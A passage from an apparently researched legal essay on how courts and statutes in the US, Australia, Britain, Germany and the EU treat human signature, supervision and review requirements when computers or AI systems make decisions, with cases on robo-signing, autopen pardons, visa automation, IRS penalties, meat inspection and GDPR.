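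The practice became known as "robo-signing", although a person signed the affidavits. Stephan was a real employee, so his signature would have satisfied a rule that required only a human one, much as the court crier satisfied the requirement for a guarantor. But the affidavits took the place of a witness whom the borrower could question. When lawyers questioned Stephan, they found that he could not support what he had sworn. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large lenders soon halted foreclosures.

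The companies argued that the faults were technical because most of the borrowers had stopped paying. A federal review of about 2,800 foreclosure files in 2011 partly supported them, finding that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. But a file may not show that the company credited a payment to the wrong account, which is the kind of error a person should catch when preparing an honest affidavit.

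In February 2012 five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the value consisted of help for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. About $1.5 billion went to people who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011, who received roughly $1,500 each. The settlement did not protect anyone from criminal charges. For about three and a half years, it also required the companies to:

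- base affidavits on the signer's personal knowledge and review of the records;
- employ enough people to do this properly;
- stop paying bonuses that encouraged haste;
- have affidavits signed by hand, except where courts allowed electronic filing.

The last rule was a new human role requirement. A handwritten signature does not prove that anyone read the document, but it slows the signer down and limits how many documents one person can sign.

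A program that compared each affidavit with the payment records would have caught errors that Stephan missed. Courts can use such checks without pretending that the program has personal knowledge. Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify that an electronic system produces accurate results, which is enough to authenticate the records it generates. Vouching for the system instead of for each record is more honest than bulk signing, because one person can understand how a system works but cannot read 10,000 files a month. However, a wrong certificate could do more harm than a wrong affidavit, since it could affect every borrower whose records passed through the system.

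### The president's autopen

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's handwritten signature. The US Constitution requires a president who approves a bill to "sign it". In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the president can do so by telling a subordinate to affix the signature, for example by autopen. The office based this advice on how people understood the word "sign" when the Constitution was written. The Knight Institute's *Signing of H.J. Res. 124* page summarises a 2002 opinion in which the office gave similar advice.

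The Office of Legal Counsel's 2005 opinion said that the president could delegate the physical act of signing a bill, but it did not suggest that he could delegate the decision to approve it. President Obama relied on this distinction in 2011, when he was abroad and Congress passed a bill that needed his signature quickly. The blog post *What Does "Sign" Mean?* discussed whether having his signature affixed would invalidate the bill.

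The distinction became a political dispute in March 2025, when President Trump declared that pardons issued by his predecessor, Joe Biden, were void because Biden had used an autopen. Trump ordered an investigation in June. Biden told the *New York Times* in July that he had made every decision himself, but the newspaper reported that for some large groups he had approved the criteria rather than each name. In October, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee argued that actions without a record of Biden's own approval were invalid. Trump announced in November that he was cancelling everything Biden had signed by autopen.

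A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders however they were signed, so the dispute matters most for pardons, which a later president generally cannot undo. Use of the autopen is a weak ground for attacking pardons. The Constitution requires a signature on bills but does not mention one for pardons. In 2024, a federal appeals court accepted that clemency need not be in writing. It still rejected a prisoner's claim that Trump had commuted his sentence during a phone call, because the evidence did not show that Trump had done so. Under that reasoning, the validity of Biden's pardons depends on whether he decided to grant them. Approving a category can count as a decision, since Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders in 1977 without naming each of them. The harder case would be if aides added people who did not meet the criteria Biden had approved.

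The autopen has held up legally, unlike the bulk affidavits, because a president's signature records a choice, and a machine can record a choice as accurately as a hand can. An affidavit states what the signer knows, and Stephan's were false even though he signed them by hand. But an autopen signature is poor evidence that the president made the choice, so its legal safety depends on other records, such as a dated note of the president's approval.

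Those records would not make a signature valid if the president had told an AI system to sign every bill that met certain criteria. The president would have approved a kind of bill before reading or hearing about the particular bill being signed. The Constitution requires approval of each bill, and under the 2005 opinion that decision must remain the president's.

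## Computer decisions treated as an official's own

Australian law requires much less personal involvement from an immigration minister deciding a visa application than the US Constitution requires from a president signing a bill. A computer program can make the visa decision in the minister's name, even if the minister has never heard of the applicant.

### How section 495A works

Parliament inserted section 495A into the Migration Act in 2001, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers. Migration Alliance's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014), a hostile post on a website for migration agents, reproduces much of the wording. The section has three steps:

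1. The minister arranges for the use of a computer program "under the Minister's control".
2. The program makes a decision, exercises a power or complies with an obligation that the law gives to the minister.
3. The minister "is taken to have" done whatever the program did.

The last step is an attribution clause. Without it, a visa holder might find that nobody with the power to grant the visa had done so. The clause also gives a disappointed applicant someone to take to court.

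The section applies to anything the minister "may, or must" do under the relevant parts of the Act. This includes powers that involve a choice as well as mechanical cases, such as a visa that the minister must grant to everyone who meets the criteria. In 2012 a senator asked what authorised the government to rely on SkillSelect, a system for inviting skilled workers to apply for visas. The immigration department cited section 495A in its reply, published as Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012).

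The Department of Home Affairs' *FOI Request*, a response under freedom-of-information law, shows how much work the clause does. Programs granted about 33.6 million visas between July 2010 and June 2021. In the busiest year, 2018–19, they granted almost 4.2 million, or 58 percent of the applications finalised for the types of visa in the department's table. The share varied widely:

| Type of visa, 2018–19 | Automatic grants | Share of finalised applications |
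|---|---|---|
| Electronic Travel Authority | 2,721,001 | 99% |
| eVisitor | 787,076 | 85% |
| Five-year resident return | 101,570 | 55% |
| Visitor | 223,280 | 10% |
| Student | 34,933 | 8% |

No minister could supervise millions of cases, so "control" has to mean control of the program, including its rules and the power to switch it off. Even that control can belong to someone other than the minister. A similar clause in Australia's *National Health Act 1953* lets the health minister arrange for a program to exercise the minister's powers under the control of the department's secretary, its most senior public servant.

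The department designed its visa systems so that they could not refuse anyone. This made the fiction fairly harmless to applicants, because nobody was refused a visa without a human considering the case. However, the department imposed this restriction itself, and section 495A would allow a program to refuse. AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs* records a commitment from March 2026 that no AI system will make administrative decisions about individuals without human review. Section 495A does not require this either. The Act refers only to "computer programs", a term that covers language models as well as checklists, and the department could drop its commitment without asking Parliament.

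### A letter with no decision behind it

*Pintarich* shows what can happen without such a clause. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to do so. He agreed to give Pintarich more time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He then typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that he did not read before it went out.

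The letter, dated 8 December 2014, offered to accept $839,115.43 if he paid it by the end of January, and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already cancelled the rest in 2014 and could not decide the matter again.

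In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle the whole debt. They still ruled against him, because a decision to cancel interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but not about the interest. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but thought such a mix-up would seldom happen.

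Justice Kerr dissented. The majority had taken its two-part definition from a case about when a tribunal's decision became final, where nobody doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the decision. Kerr agreed that the definition fit most decisions, but wrote that it might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" as governments automated their work. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would take it for a decision. People could ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, but Celantano was doing his job at the tax office. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. He added that a court's order is still a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended.

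Kerr had the better argument. The majority's test depends on what an official was thinking, which the agency can easily find out and the recipient cannot. The tax office also didn't need this test to correct mistakes, since Australian law sometimes lets an agency disregard a decision that contains a serious legal error, though the office chose not to argue that point. The majority had reason to protect public revenue from a stray sentence in a template, but its rule made Pintarich, and perhaps his bank, bear the cost of the tax office's carelessness.

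The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity. She cites a count of 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that expressly let computers make decisions. Those provisions matter more after *Pintarich* because, if every decision needs a human conclusion, a fully automated grant made without an attribution clause may not be a decision, and the agency could disown it.

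Section 495A avoids that result because it assumes that a program can "make a decision" and treats that decision as the minister's. A court that followed the approach in *Fowler* would also accept any mental process that such a decision inevitably involves, because the clause would otherwise achieve nothing.

A clause like this might not have helped Pintarich, because it would attribute to the tax office only the decisions that the office had arranged for a program to make. The office was using its template to write letters, not to decide about interest. To protect someone in his position, a clause would have to bind the agency to any automated message that a reasonable recipient would read as a decision.

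### Correcting the computer

Section 495B lets the minister replace a program's decision only if an official certifies that the program was not working correctly. The new decision must be more favourable to the applicant and one that the minister could have made under the same provision. The minister has no duty to consider using the power.

Between January 2010 and July 2021, officials issued no such certificates and the minister replaced no decisions. Home Affairs explained that no decision could be more favourable than a grant. The power was therefore useless for the system as the department had built it. The minister also cannot use the power to correct a visa granted by mistake, and must use the ordinary cancellation powers instead.

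The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes an error that section 495B would not have fixed. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, calls the complainant Mr D. He lived in Australia with his wife and two children and held a bridging visa while he sought protection. The department refused him a protection visa, but one division of a tribunal overturned the refusal and sent his case back to the department. Three months later another division, which was dealing with his family, ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because his case had already been sent back.

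Someone at Home Affairs recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction but left out the reason. In October 2023 this entry triggered the automatic cancellation of Mr D's bridging visa under a rule meant for people who had not made a lawful application to the tribunal, although he had made one and won. His employer suspended him, and the family had no income for more than two months.

The officials who dealt with Mr D afterwards also handled his case badly. When his lawyer sent them the tribunal's decision, they told Mr D to apply for a new visa. They wrongly rejected his first application on the ground that he had no protection claim pending. They rejected his second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, although they could have revoked it themselves. They also told him to stop making fresh complaints. His third application succeeded.

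The ombudsman found that Home Affairs had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department accepted all six recommendations, which included apologising, telling Mr D how to claim compensation and reviewing its safeguards for automated decisions.

The program seems to have worked as designed on an incomplete record, so an official could not honestly have certified that it was faulty. There may also have been no decision to replace. The ombudsman calls the event a cancellation, but the department described the visa as "ceasing", which suggests that the regulations ended it without anyone deciding to. If so, Mr D had a strong argument that his visa had never ended, because he had not met the condition for ending it. That argument would have helped him little while the department's records showed his employer that the visa had ended.

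### Reviewing reasoning that no official did

A court reviewing an official's decision mostly examines how the official reached it, not whether it was the best one. An attribution clause treats a computer's decision as the official's but provides no actual reasoning to examine, so each of the usual tests needs a substitute.

One test is whether the official considered everything that the statute required. In *Carrascalao* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia overturned two visa cancellations because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both files, too little time to genuinely consider their merits. A court could not judge a program by the time it took, because a program can process both files in seconds. The court could instead ask whether the required information reached the program and could have changed the result. If the program follows fixed rules, an expert can answer by reading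 the code, and a fact that the form has no box for clearly played no part. If the program is a language model, the expert would have to rerun the case many times without the fact. Either method could be more reliable than guessing how carefully a minister read a file, provided that the agency discloses the program.

A statutory duty to give reasons is harder to satisfy, because the reasons must explain how the decision-maker actually reached the result, as Australia's High Court held about a medical panel in *Wingfoot* (2013). A minister who is merely deemed to have made a decision did not reason their way to it. A fixed-rule program can list the criteria that an applicant failed, which may be clearer than an official's letter. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with what produced the answer. Such an explanation might fail the *Wingfoot* test without anyone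 noticing, because it would look like a proper statement of reasons.

The test for bias is whether a fair-minded observer might think that the decision-maker lacked an impartial mind. Ministers may hold strong views as long as they remain open to persuasion. No applicant can persuade a fixed-rule program, so all such programs would fail a literal reading of this test, including ones that treat everyone alike. The more serious danger is a program that works systematically against one group. An applicant would need results from thousands of cases to prove this, and usually only the agency has them. An attribution clause could make the problem harder to see, since a court that looked for bias in the minister personally would find none.

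Social security law has its own provision for computer decisions, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists. Treating a computer's decision as an official's own achieves least when the official has discretion. An official who has a choice must not apply a policy so rigidly that no real choice is left, and treating a program's output as the decision of a department's secretary does not show that anyone weighed the alternatives.

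A second report from the ombudsman, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, concerns 964 job seekers whose welfare payments the system cancelled without anyone considering their circumstances. The law had changed, but the system had not been updated to match. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports that the cancellations were unlawful. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the secretary had ordered a pause, so the official nominally in control of the system could not reliably stop it.

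### What Britain and Germany allow

Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 reaches much the same result as section 495A without the words "taken to have". It allows the Secretary of State's decisions to be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". British courts already treat a civil servant's decision as the minister's, and the section lets a computer take the civil servant's place. The officer is responsible for the computer's operation and need not pretend to have considered each claim.

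The British section does not exclude discretionary decisions, but computer decisions are much easier to correct than in Australia. The department can revise a benefit decision without certifying that the computer was faulty, and a claimant who is still dissatisfied can usually appeal to an independent tribunal, which can replace the decision.

Courts can also review the rules behind the program. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal heard the case of four working mothers whose universal credit, a monthly benefit, varied greatly from month to month. When a payday fell on a weekend or holiday, their employers paid them early, and the system counted two months' wages in one month. The government objected to the cost and difficulty of changing the system, but the court held that failing to provide for such cases was irrational. The judges did not need to consider the computer's state of mind,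 because they were reviewing people's choice about how the calculation should work.

Germany is stricter about which decisions a machine may make. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has let automatic systems issue an administrative act on their own, but only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", meaning room for judgment that the courts will not second-guess. A program could therefore calculate a fixed fee but not choose between a warning and a fine.

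This limit avoids most of the difficulty with discretion, since the decision involves no choice that the program could fail to make. Automation can still extend to hard questions, because German courts treat many vague legal terms as having one correct meaning, which the courts can check in full. Such a term leaves the authority no margin of assessment, even if people often disagree about it. A more specific statute can also depart from section 35a.

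Another German rule might have helped Mr D. An authority that uses automatic systems must consider relevant facts a person reports that the automatic procedure would miss. Tax law applies this idea by requiring tax returns to include a space where taxpayers can explain why an official should look at their case. Filling it in takes the return out of the fully automatic process.

### Australian reform after Robodebt

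Australia has no general law of this kind, although the Robodebt scheme gave it a strong reason to pass one. The government averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and demanded repayment of welfare from those whose reported fortnightly earnings did not match. Many had worked irregularly and owed nothing. In July 2023, a royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

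The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records a public consultation that ended in January 2025 and drew more than 40 submissions. The department was still considering the framework in May 2026. Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that the government listed it among its AI safety priorities that July. There is still no government bill more than three years after the royal commission.

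The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal legislation, tells agencies that a computer needs express statutory authority to make an administrative decision. The statute must also nominate, by position or title, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility. Attribution clauses therefore have a human role requirement of their own. But the same paragraph lets the agency nominate "the entity itself" if the entity is a separate legal person, in which case no human need be named. The note also tells agencies to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating anything that involves discretion or judgment, but it does not forbid such automation.

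Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prohibit automating discretionary judgments, with exceptions, and require that people be able to override high-risk systems. Agencies would have to explain automated decisions to the people affected, and a public register would list the systems in use. The bill was still before parliament in late November, and such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

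Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) points to a dispute over care for older people, in which an algorithm made the final funding decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors could not change the algorithm's result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. These assessors were qualified and had met the applicants. In October the ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The government expects to introduce a review process for exceptional cases in January 2027.

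From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organisations covered by federal privacy law, including government agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper from the information regulator, sought views on how to apply the duty. The disclosure would tell someone like Mr D that a computer might end his visa, but it would not explain why a computer had ended it.

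### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appeared to go further than any of these countries in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's public services website. Rama announced that it would take charge of public procurement and make tenders free of corruption.

The legal change was much smaller. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister, so the duties stayed with a human politician. It did not appoint Diella to an office. Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible to sit in parliament, which requires citizenship. The decree also had no equivalent of section 495A. For Diella's choice of a winning bidder to have legal effect, a public body with power to award the contract would still have to adopt it, or parliament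 would have to change the law.

The promise about corruption soon ran into the problem that people control the system. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, during an investigation into alleged tender-rigging. At the end of that year, Diella was still legally a project for which the prime minister was responsible.

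## When a supervisor's approval is no longer required

American tax law exempts many computer-generated penalties from a rule that otherwise involves two people, whereas Australia and Britain let a computer's decision count as an official's own. Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements*, bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from imposing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the individual who decided on it, or a designated higher official, has personally approved it in writing. The rule does not cover certain listed penalties, such as those for filing or paying late, or any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

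### Why a second person had to agree

Congress passed the supervisory approval rule in 1998. Without it, an examiner who had found unpaid tax could threaten a penalty, then offer to drop it if the taxpayer stopped disputing the tax. A Senate report, quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Supervisory approval of penalties* (2020), said the IRS should impose penalties only where appropriate, not "as a bargaining chip." The rule therefore required approval from a supervisor, who was not negotiating with the taxpayer.

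The exemption would make sense if threats were the only concern, since the software does not negotiate. But a supervisor can also catch mistakes, which software makes too.

Even when the examiner is human, requiring a supervisor's approval protects taxpayers less than it seems to. Under regulations in force since December 2024, a supervisor can usually approve a penalty at any time before the IRS mails the formal notice that lets the taxpayer go to the Tax Court. In one of the official examples, the supervisor approves a penalty after the taxpayer has agreed to pay it. The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) responds to critics that no court has ever found that an employee tried to use a penalty as a bargaining chip. This is some evidence that the problem is rare, although a threat made by telephone would leave little trace.

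The supervisor need not explain the approval either. The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written supervisory approval requirement for penalty* describes a 2025 case in which a supervisor's signature on a letter was enough to approve a penalty of about $45.6 million against an information technology company. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Approval, Reasoned Decision Making, and the Limits of APA Review* (2025) discusses an unsuccessful argument that administrative law required reasoned decision-making as well as a timely signature.

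### The same penalty with and without an examiner

Suppose a taxpayer reports $30,000 of tax but owes $40,000. The $10,000 underpayment exceeds both $5,000 and a tenth of the correct tax, so the law treats it as a "substantial understatement" and adds a 20 percent penalty, or $2,000. Whether a supervisor has to approve the penalty depends on who proposed it and whether the taxpayer replied.

| | Examiner proposes the penalty | Software proposes it and the taxpayer does not reply | Software proposes it and the taxpayer disputes it |
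|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the penalty applies? | The examiner | The program | An IRS employee who considers the reply |
| Must a supervisor approve it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What does the taxpayer pay? | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000, or less if the reply succeeds |

Automating the examiner's job has also removed the supervisor, even though no one automated the supervisor's job. The statute defines the supervisor by reference to "the individual" who made the first decision, so when software makes that decision, there is no one to supervise.

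The Tax Court accepted this result in *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019). The Walquists claimed an $87,648 deduction under a theory popular with tax protesters and did not report $1,215 in unemployment benefits. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, an IRS system sent them a letter proposing $13,832 in tax and a $2,766.40 penalty. They did not respond within 30 days, so the system issued the formal notice, and no human examiner reviewed the penalty. In a passage quoted by Tax Notes, the court held that a penalty determined "mathematically by a computer software program" without a human examiner fell within the plain words of the exemption.

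That is the natural reading of the words, and it suits an understatement penalty because the program only has to compare two numbers. But the Walquists failed to appear for trial and made frivolous arguments, for which the court fined them another $12,500, so the judge probably heard little serious argument about where the exemption should end.

### What counts as a reply

The 2024 regulations treat a penalty as automatic if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. The penalty stops being automatic only if the taxpayer challenges it, or the tax behind it, and an employee considers the challenge before the penalty becomes final. Asking for more time isn't enough, and in the regulations' example, a taxpayer who gets an extension but sends nothing further receives a penalty that no one has approved. *Journal of Accountancy* reports that under IRS guidance, the exemption from supervisor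 approval can apply even when the post office returned the notice as undeliverable and the IRS could not find another address.

The exemption ends only if an employee considers the taxpayer's challenge, which gives the IRS an incentive to ignore it. One commenter warned that the IRS could do this to keep the exemption. The IRS replied that its policy is to consider such letters fully and fairly. It added that if it did ignore one, no individual would have decided on the penalty, so it could not get approval from "the (non-existent) individual's supervisor".

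This answer leaves out half of the approval rule, which also lets a "higher level official" chosen by the Treasury approve a penalty. The Treasury could designate an official to approve penalties that software proposes, at least when a taxpayer has written in and received no answer. The IRS has a stronger objection, which is that this would slow down an automated process that Congress presumably wanted to protect.

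### Whether software can find negligence

Most automatic penalties are uncontroversial. The IRS imposed 38.2 million income tax penalties on individuals, estates and trusts in the 2023 fiscal year. Over 98 percent were of four types that it generally imposes electronically, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Require an Employee to Determine and a Supervisor to Approve All Negligence Penalties*. The largest type was for late payment, which a program can establish from a date.

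The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the independent Taxpayer Advocate Service inside the IRS, objects to treating negligence the same way. The negligence penalty is also 20 percent, but it applies to someone who failed to make a reasonable attempt to comply. IRS software proposes it when a taxpayer, for the second year in a row, omits income that a bank or employer reported. The software does not check whether the bank's form contained an error or went to an old address. A taxpayer who could explain the omission may never see the notice, or may accept the extra tax without realising that avoiding the penalty requires a separate reply.

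The IRS has defended this approach since at least 2002. In *When Is A Penalty Automatically Calculated Through Electronic Means?*, Christine, a contributor to a tax procedure blog, quotes the agency's reasoning that the program applies "uniform factual criteria", under which a second omission shows a lack of ordinary care. Christine replies that human examiners should use uniform criteria too, and that it is hard to name a penalty decision that a program could not make in theory. If programming a criterion is enough to make a judgment "automatic", the exemption grows whenever software improves. When the same objection came up in 2024, the IRS answered that whether to automate a particular penalty was a policy question outside the scope of its regulations.

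The Taxpayer Advocate Service is right about the result but overstates one of its reasons, that a computer cannot analyse a taxpayer's state of mind and efforts to comply. A current AI system could read a taxpayer's explanation and weigh it against the records, perhaps more thoroughly than a busy examiner, and even simple software could compare two addresses. The larger problem is that nobody can judge a taxpayer's reasons for an omission before learning what they were, and a human supervisor looking at the same two rows of figures would know little more. A supervisor's approval would help most if the examiner first had to try to contact the taxpayer.

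The Advocate's proposed amendment would therefore restore both human roles by requiring an employee to determine negligence before a supervisor approved the penalty.

### Supervising the program

*Piper Trucking & Leasing v. Commissioner* (2023) extended the exemption. The ordinary penalty for an employer that failed to file its workers' wage forms was $250 a form, up to $3 million a year. If the employer intentionally disregarded the duty to file, the penalty was $500 a form with no limit. Camp explains in *Lesson From The Tax Court* that the IRS had programmed its system to presume intentional disregard and start with the higher figure. Piper Trucking did not answer the IRS's letter. The Tax Court held that no supervisor needed to approve the penalty, even though the program had selected the most severe of several options.

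Camp, a law professor at Texas Tech University, accepts that the IRS needs bulk processing but objects that a programming choice has changed the default penalty Congress set. There is a reasonable case for presuming intent, because the Social Security Administration is supposed to send two warning letters first. Somebody must have decided that two unanswered letters were good evidence of intent, but section 6751(b) did not require that person's supervisor to approve the decision.

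Camp offers three remedies. Courts could limit the exemption to a statute's default penalty. The IRS could be required to justify its rules while designing the program. More disruptively, a court could treat the program as a regulation, requiring the IRS to consult the public before changing it.

Justifying the rules at the design stage best fits the original purpose of requiring approval. An official who approved the presumption in *Piper* could examine a sample of past cases to see how often taxpayers who stayed silent were in fact defiant, which no supervisor could learn from a single file. A duty table would then show that the duty to approve had moved from the individual penalty to the program, whereas now that duty is lost. Approving the program would still not catch unusual cases, such as a taxpayer whose warning letters went to a former address, so a human would still need to consider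 the case of anyone who replies.

Congress has focused on penalties that humans propose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* (2025), which the House passed that December, would require a supervisor's approval before the IRS sends any written communication about a penalty. It would also define the supervisor as the person the examiner reports to. The House Ways and Means Committee's *HR 5346 One Pager* (2025) says examiners can currently "shop around for sympathetic supervisors". The bill would not change the exemption for automatic penalties. By making penalties harder for examiners to impose, it would give the IRS another reason to have software propose them.

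A broader bill, the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, passed the Senate on 30 September 2026 (Erb, *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House*, 2026). A summary of an earlier version, *The Taxpayer Assistance and Services Act* (2026), lists provisions that would change the timing of approval and extend the rule to multi-year bans on claiming tax credits. Business groups were still urging the House to pass the bill on 10 November (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Coalition in Support of the TAS Act*, 2026), and it will expire if the House does not act before this Congress ends. A separate Senate bill from 2025, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would remove the automatic exemption for those credit bans. Lawmakers can therefore restore the second human for one type of decision and keep automation for others.

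### Inspectors who watched other people inspect

The human role requirement in American meat law applies to the product, since federal statutes require government inspectors to examine the carcasses of slaughtered livestock and poultry. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture began testing a system in which company employees examined the carcasses and removed bad ones, while federal inspectors oversaw the employees. Inspectors were spending their time looking for visible defects, but the bacteria that make people ill are invisible, so the department wanted to free staff to check how plants controlled those bacteria.

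A union of federal employees sued. In *AFGE v. Glickman* (2000), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled that the statutes required inspectors to decide for themselves whether a carcass was fit for sale. Watching other people inspect carcasses did not meet that requirement.

Under the department's revised system, company employees would still sort the carcasses first. A federal inspector at a fixed point near the end of each line would then examine every carcass that remained. The union argued that this was still not enough. In *AFGE v. Veneman* (2002) the same court accepted the revised system because a federal inspector now examined each carcass and decided whether it could pass, and nothing in the statutes prevented the company from removing bad ones first. The court also considered that the programme was an experiment, and did not rule out a challenge to a permanent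 version.

The two decisions draw a usable line between helping the person in a role and replacing them. A plant could replace its sorters with cameras and an AI system without affecting the inspector's duty, because the inspector must examine the carcass regardless of who handled it earlier. Under the tax rule, by contrast, replacing the first worker ends the second worker's duty. An AI system could not replace the poultry inspector, because the poultry statute defines an inspector as a government employee or official.

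But the legal requirement guarantees only a minimum of human inspection. The department's permanent 2014 poultry rules allowed processing lines to run at up to 140 birds a minute with one inspector at the end. At that speed, the inspector has less than half a second for each bird. The inspector satisfies the statute by looking, even if the look reveals little, and a company's cameras might find more defects. The department could have been right about food safety and still lost in *Glickman*, because the court was deciding whose judgment Congress required, not whose was better.

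### Who can supervise a stockbroker

Stockbroking firms in the United States must follow Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), their self-regulatory body. The rule imposes both kinds of duty. It attaches a duty to the worker by requiring a firm to assign each registered person to an appropriately registered representative or principal, who is responsible for supervising that person's activities. It also attaches a duty to the work by requiring a registered principal to review all of the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing.

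An AI system could not be the supervisor under this text, because principals normally must pass a qualification examination and FINRA's by-laws describe registered persons as natural persons. Firms can use software to help their principals, but FINRA reminded them in 2024 that they remain responsible for the reliability of AI tools in their supervisory systems.

The by-laws' definition also means that an AI system cannot be the supervised person. If a firm replaced a broker with an AI agent, the duty to assign that broker a supervisor would apply to no one, much as in *Walquist*. A principal would still have to review the agent's trades, however, because they would still be the firm's transactions. The general duty to maintain a supervisory system would also cover the employees who deployed the agent.

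FINRA's commentary on the rule allows a "risk-based" system, under which a principal need not examine every transaction in detail if the system directs attention to the riskiest ones. Software can select these. A federal poultry inspector at least glances at every bird, whereas a principal may never see most trades. That is reasonable when a firm makes thousands of trades a day, but it gives the software great influence over what the principal can discover. If the trading agent and the selecting software relied on the same underlying model, both might miss the same problems, and the affected trades would then not be flagged for the principal. Also reviewing a random sample of trades would give the principal a chance of finding what the software had missed.

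## Whether an AI reviewer can satisfy a human review clause

The tax penalty rule requires a second human only when a human acts first, whereas human review clauses apply when a decision is automated. They require a person to check the decision, to be able to override it, or to take part in making it. As AI systems get better at checking work, companies have a growing incentive to ask whether an AI system could be the reviewer.

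### Human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand "human intervention on the part of the controller" (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data), give their point of view and contest the result.

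An AI reviewer does not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. A decision that one program makes and another approves is still based solely on automated processing, and the second program's approval is not human intervention. The article does not specify what a human reviewer must do, but under guidelines from European privacy regulators, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

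The EU's Court of Justice went further that December, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated how likely people were to repay, and lenders decided whether to lend. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A process can therefore involve an automated decision even when an employee has the final say. The same reasoning could apply to an employee who adopts whatever an AI reviewer recommends.

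The EU may soon reword Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital rules. It would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a permission to make them in the same three situations. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that human intervention could become a formality. National governments prefer the existing structure, and the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a draft that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions.

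The governments do agree with the Commission about contracts. At present, a customer can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan contract if an employee could have made the decision. The June draft in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026) would rule out that argument. Customers could still demand human intervention, but more of them would have to ask before a human got involved.

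None of this is law yet. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* on 22 October 2026 that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament agreed its position. Campaigners were still appealing to lawmakers on 19 November, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

### Natural persons under the AI Act

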